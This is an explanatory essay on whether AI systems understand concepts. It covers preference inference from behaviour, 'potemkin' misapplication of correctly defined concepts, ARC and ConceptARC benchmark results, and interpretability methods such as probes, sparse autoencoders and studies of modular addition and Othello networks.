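| What Sam wants | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How he chooses | What he does |
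|---|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest reward | Smokes |
| Not to smoke | −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest reward | Smokes |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | He follows his habit whatever the rewards are | Smokes |

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that Sam wants to quit but gives in to temptation. Evans and colleagues model temptation by supposing that people undervalue anything they have to wait for. In their simplest example, a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 feels like $3.44 (110/32) and the $100 like $3.23 (100/31). When the thirtieth day comes, they switch and take the $100. Sam might likewise prefer every evening to skip the next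 day's cigarettes, and then smoke them anyway.

This explanation fits Sam's behaviour, but so do the other three. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what Sam would do in every situation, including if cigarettes cost ten times as much. Asking Sam would not help either, because his answers are also behaviour. If he says "I wish I could stop", he could be a contented smoker who finds it rewarding to say so. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to a dishonest politician's speech. Listeners can learn something about the politician from it, but it is not literally true.

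The choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to help Sam. Keeping him supplied with cigarettes would be the best thing a robot could do if he wanted to smoke and the worst if he wanted not to. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general result by Everitt and colleagues, which is that whatever a machine does, its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function.

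### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this rule does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since any correct explanation of Sam generates his behaviour, it cannot be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. But a few extra lines of code can turn the bare description into any of the three explanations in the table. For example, "give a reward of 1 for whatever Sam does, and choose the highest reward" takes hardly any extra code. So these three explanations are about as simple as an explanation of Sam can be.

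Simplicity also cannot distinguish an explanation from its opposite. One can take the sensible explanation of Sam, put a minus sign in front of all his rewards, and have the planner reverse the sign again before using them. The two changes cancel out, so the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. Under the new explanation, however, Sam wants to be ill or injured and, apart from smoking, is very bad at achieving this.

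These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Sam can be written as a single character, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, one that can briefly express basic operations such as putting in a minus sign.

They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how strong each of Sam's biases is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Researchers have found that Americans and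 Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

This part of the argument is weaker. Something in Sam's brain produces his behaviour, and an accurate description of it, even a long one, might be the shortest explanation. A similar argument would also seem to show that simplicity is useless in physics, because one could "explain" the history of the universe by a law that lists everything that happens. Physicists are not persuaded by this.

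But even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, its opposite is almost as short, so the problem of the minus signs remains. Physicists can ignore the difference between two theories that differ only by a pair of minus signs that cancel out, because the theories make the same predictions, but for someone who wants to help Sam, the difference determines whether to help him quit.

A rule could exclude the explanations in the table, for example by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that mixtures would then take their place, such as one in which Sam wants to smoke on weekdays and smokes out of habit at weekends. Each new rule would leave other strange explanations.

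### The assumptions people make about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they choose, which observation alone cannot establish. If a machine assumes that people are at least weakly rational, it can rule out the Sam who always does the opposite of what he wants. It can rule out the contented smoker by assuming that sincere regret usually reflects what someone wants.

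The theorem applies to people too, yet they often agree about what someone wants, so they must also make such assumptions. Evans and colleagues found some evidence of this. They showed 50 people a character who ate at a doughnut shop on two trips. On another trip, he took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop and ate at a vegetarian café. 54% of the participants thought he preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this was not a clear majority, but participants were evidently not just counting his choices. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that a character liked the café were shown her heading towards it but ending up eating doughnuts. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

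Armstrong suggests that people interpret each other with a built-in theory of mind, partly by imagining that others have beliefs and preferences like their own. This would explain why nobody seriously considers the Sam who wants nothing. It also makes the task look easier than it is. Paying more for chocolate because it tastes better is a preference, and paying more because of one's social security number is a bias. People see the difference at once, but Armstrong thinks the two are formally very similar.

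Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for machines. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a machine to learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are so entangled that a few examples do not separate them. The machine then treats a psychology paper as just another thing that a human did, and greater intelligence does not help. Language models have since learned from this kind of material, and they readily interpret "I wish I could stop" as people do. This favours the optimistic possibility, but Armstrong's worry was about cases far from any of the examples, so success with a familiar case like Sam's does not resolve it.

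Looking inside a person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She might want to win his money or to charm him by letting him win. If her decision procedure uses the cards to estimate her chances and matches the bet when her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's confident manner and matches the bet when her chances are poor, she wants to charm him. But an observer would have to know which of her brain states represented cards and which represented Bob, and this is the symbol grounding problem again, now in a human brain.

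Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and add information from outside the behaviour. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards it was meant to achieve, so that the network learns to infer rewards from behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards even from very poor attempts, as accurately as the attempts allowed. The method works only if new behaviour is of the same kind as the training examples and someone knows the correct rewards for those examples in advance. To apply it to smokers, researchers would need many cases in which they already knew what the person really wanted, which they could not know without normative assumptions of their own.

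The assumptions also have to be right. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues showing that, in some settings, even a tiny error about how people choose can lead to an enormous error about what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a model that matches behaviour perfectly can recover the wrong rewards, and may then mispredict what people would do under different conditions. Much of the work on human error also assumes that people follow a fixed policy, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes. That would be a poor assumption about someone who is gradually learning to quit.

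Even a correct account of a person's wants and beliefs would leave a moral question open. De Font-Reaulx considers a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. A machine could help him get what he wants now, or what he would want if he knew the truth. Someone has to decide which of these the machine should help him get, and no further facts about the smoker will settle that.

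## Tests of whether models can use the concepts they define

Examiners usually assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models. They found many cases in which a model defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. They called these potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

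### Why an exam that works for people may not work for models

Mancoridis and colleagues begin with the set X of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and possible examples of one. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

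if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept could get every question in S right.

Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways: as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, as one with 5, 8 and 5, or as any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation will reject it. But a language model might have an interpretation that no person has. It might reject 5-8-5 poems and every haiku about winter. This model would pass the test, and each haiku about winter would be a potemkin.

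An exam designed for people is therefore sure to work on models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. More exams of the same kind can't establish this, so Mancoridis and colleagues instead looked for mistakes that a person who had passed the exam would not make.

### The potemkin experiment

They used 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 3,159 labelled data points. A correct definition served as the keystone. The models then had to use the concept in three ways:

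- **Classifying.** The model decided whether something was an example of the concept. For the biases, the examples were Reddit posts that psychologists had already labelled.
- **Generating.** The model produced an example that met extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

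The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which measures how often they then misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

The 0.55 is double the models' error rate for classifying examples, which was about 27.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that random guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The rates for generating and editing examples are ordinary error rates, so the models made more mistakes on those tasks than on classifying, although the published figures suggest the opposite.

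One criticism is that people have potemkins too, since students memorise definitions, pass exams and then cannot apply what they learned. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Their figures therefore can't be used to work out how much wider the gap between defining and using a concept is in models than in people.

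The researchers considered the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they counted a model as passing only if it also classified several examples correctly. This made only a modest difference to how often it got ten further examples right.

Some of the tasks also require more than a grasp of the concept. A model might be asked to construct a three-by-three game with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs, which many economics students would struggle to do without paper. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail this task by losing track of the payoffs. That kind of explanation is less plausible for the misclassified slant rhymes and the bad ABAB poem.

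### Models that contradict themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with what it had been asked to produce about 32% of the time. The rate was 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are reasoning models.

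Models that gave consistent answers could still be wrong, however. DeepSeek-R1 classified examples somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning, but it did worse at editing, with a potemkin rate of 0.52 against V3's 0.36.

In another test, models that had answered a question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and marked their own answers. They also marked answers they had deliberately made slightly wrong. On average, the marking was wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and marks it as right.

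A mistake in using a concept doesn't always show a misunderstanding of it. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. A person who lost count of the generations might do the same without being confused about what a cousin is.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Later experiments have tested newer models, mostly on puzzles rather than haikus and biases.

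### Right answers from the wrong rule

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well people and machines work out unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection of 480 puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

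*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, asking each for the rule behind its answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. People who saw the grids as pictures had solved 73%.

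The rules made o3's result look less impressive. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote exactly that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit every demonstration but produced the wrong answer on the test grid.

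An accidental rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to identify the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours, putting their code numbers in order and taking the second smallest. Its answer was correct, so anyone looking only at the score would have concluded that it understood the concept of a middle.

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. When o3 was allowed to run Python code, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is imperfect, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures, which contain no code numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people given rows of digits might take the same shortcuts.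 But they reply that others had credited models with human-like abstraction because of ARC scores obtained with digits, and that this inference was unsafe regardless of what people would have done.

An unintended rule isn't always a sign of poor understanding. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule changed any cell that touched an empty region connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as a substitute for the real concept, but a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. This rule will work on many new grids, whereas the rule about code numbers will fail as soon as someone recolours the puzzle. Understanding depends on how far a rule generalises, which is a separate question from whether people would have thought of it.

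The models also may not have used the rules they stated, although the stated rule matched the answer in over 90% of cases. When Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on a sample of puzzles, the rule received the same classification all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Their results therefore describe tendencies across many answers better than how a model handles any particular puzzle.

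The benchmark can overestimate a model's competence when the puzzles are in digits and underestimate it when they are in pictures. Given images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A model could make these mistakes even if it understood the concept.

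A later check by the same group suggests that GPT-5.2, like o3, depends on the digits. The group replaced each digit in the original ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as "?" for 1. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The puzzles were logically unchanged, so part of the score depended on a familiar format, but the model kept most of its score, at least on the easier puzzles.

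### One rule used in five ways

Producing the right grid is only one way to use a rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the potemkin test to ARC by checking whether a model could use the same rule in five other ways:

- **Definition.** The model writes a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
- **Classification.** It judges whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, and must get all five right.
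- **Generation.** It invents a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing.** It repairs a pair that breaks the rule.
- **Inversion.** It receives an "after" grid and finds a "before" grid that would lead to it.

Separate programs mark the answers. Beger and colleagues used the 400 public training puzzles from the original ARC, which the models had probably met in training, so the conditions were favourable. The results, in percentages, were:

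| Model | Correct grid on the standard test | Passed all five new tests | Expected if results on the five tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 |

The large drop from the first column of figures to the second doesn't by itself show that a model can no longer follow a rule when it has to use it differently, because requiring five passes lowers anyone's score. A solver with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if the results were independent. The last column gives the same calculation for each model's actual pass rates. Every model did better than this calculation predicts, because some puzzles are easier than others in all five tests.

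To separate the two explanations, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and repeated each test ten times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials that gave each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% of trials that gave one kind of test five times. The difference was only about five percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Without the generation test it almost vanished, at 15.0% against 14.4%. Most of the inconsistency on these puzzles came from GPT-5.4 passing a test once and failing the same kind of test the next time.

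PotARCin also provides something close to a potemkin rate for newer models. Beger and colleagues picked out the cases in which a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's own examples, and looked at how it did on three of the other tests. They emphasise that when the model's answer was wrong, it agreed with the model's own program only 21.1% of the time. But a correct program is bound to disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure says little. It is more informative to ask how often the answers were wrong, and their counts give the following error rates, in percentages:

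| Model | Judging a pair | Generating a pair | Inverting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 18 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 17 | 8 |

These rates are well below those of the 2025 experiment. They show that a model that can state a rule now usually applies it correctly when the puzzle is familiar, but they can't prove that models have improved, because the two sets of rates come from different tasks.

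Models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, and none passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 had written a program that solved a new puzzle's examples, it misjudged 22% of the pairs and failed to generate a valid one in 42% of cases, though these figures come from only 60 such programs. The worst mistakes involved wrong answers made by people. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these on the new puzzles but hardly ever accepted errors that a program had introduced. People's errors tend to come from a plausible misreading of the rule, so they are a good test of whether a solver can tell the rule from similar ones.

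Two things might make the models look worse than they are. First, Beger and colleagues mostly ran them at low reasoning effort, and Claude's rate of passing all five tests on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no budget for thinking. Second, a few members of the team tried each new puzzle to check that it was solvable, but only in its standard version, so nobody knows how often people would pass all five tests.

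### Many puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has only ten basic puzzles for each concept, with three test grids apiece, and they have been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For example, "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle" and "delete whatever is inside the rectangle" share a concept but not an action. They used the program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept, with ten test grids per puzzle. Someone who had not designed the puzzles identified the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

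Mondorf and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%), but badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It seems to have more trouble comparing objects than locating them. The researchers suggest that the way their puzzles display the count may partly explain the low score on "count".

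Radouane and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested the spatial concepts of direction and distance, so success with "above" on a small grid may not carry over to geography.

Qwen solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles. If it had always either found the rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten for about 63%. The actual figure lies between these, which suggests that the model often had part of the rule, or had all of it and applied it unreliably. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain much of this, because for 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

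### The rise in ARC scores

Scores on the standard versions of ARC have risen quickly. The winning program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the private test puzzles, and a preview of o3, at its high-effort setting, then solved 88% of a similar set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, confirmed a score of 97.5% on the original ARC in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed puzzles of earlier versions with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

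GPT-6 Astra also has a score of 99.9% from the same day, obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can keep track of. The foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, produced the 62.7% score, while the 99.9% run used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing models. The 99.9% score may better indicate what the model can do with a good harness, but it measures the model and the harness together.

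This progress makes it risky to draw conclusions about current systems from the potemkin experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the better models in PotARCin, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and within six months a newer model had scored more than a hundred times as much. Anyone who takes Opus 4.6's difficulties as evidence of a permanent limit would have to explain the newer model's score.

The higher scores count correct solutions without showing which rules produced them, so the question ConceptARC raised is still open. An interactive environment probably gives accidental rules more chances to fail, since a solver has to keep acting on its idea of how the environment works. But people had also thought the original ARC was hard to solve by shortcuts.

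### What a pass or a failure can establish

A clear potemkin shows that a model's correct definition of a concept is not enough evidence that the model has the concept. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept altogether, since o3 failed many picture puzzles after stating the right rule, and it is no evidence that a machine could never have the concept.

A pass is also limited evidence, because nobody has a list of the ways a model might misinterpret a concept. Each new kind of question rules out some misinterpretations, but without the list nobody can prove that a set of questions is a keystone for models. A model can also score highly through practice, without general ability. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only about 18 million weights from scratch on the ConceptARC-100 puzzles, so it learned little beyond their 1,600 rules. It was given 24 worked examples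 of each rule, while the language models were given three, and it solved 77.4% of the test grids, more than any language model they tested.

If understanding is an ability, researchers should keep testing a network with new and varied questions until they doubt its understanding no more than they would a person's. No number of correct answers would convince Searle that the network understands. If understanding requires an internal model, researchers also need to find out what is inside the network.

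Mondorf and colleagues made a start on this by recording the activity inside Qwen after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared the activity for one puzzle with the activity for two others, one that shared its action, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that did not. The puzzle that shared the action produced the more similar activity 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure at the same layer of the network was 64.5%.

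The model therefore groups puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the designers had in mind. This might help explain why its rules so often differ from the ones people expect, but Mondorf and colleagues point out that they found only a correlation. To learn whether Qwen relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle, someone would have to change its internal activity directly and see whether the answer changed.

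## Concepts found by examining the insides of models

The recordings of Qwen's activity belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute. The field has separate tools for finding information in a network and for testing whether the network uses it.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes a text, each unit in a layer produces a number, and together these numbers form a list, x. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read some piece of information from x. To build one, researchers run the network on many texts, label each text by whether it is about birds, say, and train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

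w · x + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and answers "bird" if the result is positive. Suppose a layer has only two units, which produce (3, 1) for a text about sparrows and (1, 3) for one about trains. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the probe gets 3 − 1 = 2 for the sparrows and 1 − 3 = −2 for the trains. If it also works on new texts, the layer carries information about birds.

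The network may still make no use of that information. A detective can infer from mud on a car that someone drove it through a field, but the mud plays no part in making the car go. The labels can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a probe for "politician" may instead detect "person" or "politics" unless researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully.

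An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers keep the input the same, change the network's activity while it runs, and watch the output. They can delete part of the activity (ablation) or amplify it (steering). Damage to any important part of a network will disturb its output somehow, so the output has to change in the particular way researchers would expect if the activity had its supposed meaning.

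With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder helps them discover features they had not thought of, where a feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one kind of thing. Features are hard to see directly because networks seem to store far more of them than they have units, so each unit takes part in many. The autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them:

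1. Researchers record a layer's activity on a large number of texts.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each list of activity into a much longer list, and then to rebuild the original from the longer one.
3. A penalty keeps almost every entry in the longer list at or near zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each text with only a few entries.
4. Researchers read the texts that produce a high value for a given entry and guess what it stands for.

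In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and nothing else activated it as strongly. When the team set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences what Claude writes about the bridge, but a setting so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence about how Claude uses the feature in ordinary conversations.

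Researchers still disagree about how far to trust sparse autoencoders. Beckmann and Queloz list several known faults, such as features that stop working on new kinds of text. They also cite Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders can produce interpretable features from a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to test a feature that looks meaningful by intervening on it before they can attribute it to the network.

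### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a very small network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Numbers wrap around at 113, like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums in training.

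It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network was doing:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
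2. It combines the two numbers by means of a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for sines. This adds the angles, and the wrapping happens by itself because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k, adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total.

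One value of k would not be enough. With k = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71 (13) scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, and 14 scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

To check that the network relied on these five waves, the team removed them, and performance fell to chance. Removing all the others, 95% of the total, slightly improved performance. At various points during training, the team also tested the network with the five waves removed, to see how well it did by memory alone, and with only those five kept, to see how far the general procedure had developed. The procedure had been developing gradually long before the test score jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers.

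The network began as something like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, and ended as something like EQUATION. A model-based account gives good reason to say that it understands addition modulo 113, though it can't do anything else with numbers, such as counting objects.

Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication found a dense muddle of waves, which suggested a less orderly procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the muddle to the mathematical tool those studies used. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent makes the pattern simple and shows that the network is again adding on a circle. So a failure to find a concept inside a network may only mean that researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

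### A board that researchers can edit

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs and flips them to the player's colour, so one move can change much of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, even after an opening move that the researchers had kept out of its training. Leaving out that opening removed about a quarter of all possible games from the training data.

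Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board inside the model. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. Probes that powerful, however, might have been computing the board rather than reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these probes read the board almost perfectly.

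Both teams also edited their network's internal activity. Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's internal board but left the list of moves unchanged, and the network produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe results, because the edited board existed only in the network's activity.

Towards the end of a game, when few squares are left, the network seems to use simpler rules instead of its internal board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Lin and colleagues later found many narrow rules inside it, including one that updates certain squares only after someone plays A4 with particular neighbouring squares occupied. Othello is also a closed world with perfect information, so the result does not show that a network could keep track of what is happening in a kitchen or a war.

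### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how it is connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure:

| Level | What the model has inside it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that responds to a thing however a text or picture presents it | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
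| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, and sometimes a record that changes as the facts change | Recall of facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played; the Othello board |
| Principled | A compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases in place of stored answers | Addition modulo 113 |

The paper's "conceptual understanding" is less than the term usually implies. A feature for the bridge shows that Claude can recognise the bridge under many descriptions, but not that Claude can define it or reason about it. The paper accepts that much of the evidence for the highest level comes from a toy network, but adds that researchers have found comparable circuits (parts of a network that each carry out one particular computation) in working language models.

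They also describe language models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 while others work out the last digit, and the combination gives 95. Researchers have also found a circuit that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other circuits, which respond to how plausible the statements are, can override it. A model may then reject a valid argument because it contains an implausible statement, such as that some apples are institutions.

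This could explain some of the potemkins. GPT-4o might have represented the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed the poem by some cruder method, though nobody has shown this.

Beckmann and Queloz are more doubtful that models can discover a new principle after training has ended. They based this partly on how models performed on ARC puzzles, but newer models do far better on them.

### Watching concepts form and fade

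Most of these studies examine a network after it has learned. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied models as they learned. They took 1,000 ordinary concepts, half of them concrete, like "dog", and half abstract, like "love", and gave each an invented name so that no model could already know it. If "dog" became "wug", for example, a model would learn that a wug can run, then have to complete a differently worded sentence stating the same fact.

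For each of 500 concepts, the team looked for a circuit that could by itself preserve 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. The circuits became more densely connected as the model learned, and stabilized after about five passes through the data. When the team then trained the model on biographies of made-up people, the circuits briefly grew denser still, then became sparser as the model forgot what it had learned.

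GPT-2 Large tended to learn concepts with denser circuits better, with a correlation of 0.45, and to forget them more later, with a correlation of 0.46. Random circuits gave correlations near zero. In three newer models the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.42. GPT-2 Large also learned concepts less well alongside similar ones. It gave the right answers an average probability of 0.575 when it learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, compared with 0.759 for the 100 least similar.

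Yao and colleagues used this to reduce forgetting. They taught GPT-2 Large some recent facts and then trained it on the biographies, after which it recalled 1.9% of the facts. Rehearsing a random 1% of the earlier material raised recall to 11.8%, and choosing the 1% with the densest circuits raised it to 22.5%. The advantage was much smaller when half the material was rehearsed, with recall of 86.5% for the half with the densest circuits and 82.5% for a random half.

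This is a modest but real case of using the inside of a model to influence what training produces. However, the model learned how to complete sentences about a wug, and the experiment did not test whether it could recognise a wug from a description or work out what would happen if a wug met a cat.

### Accurate predictions without the right law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

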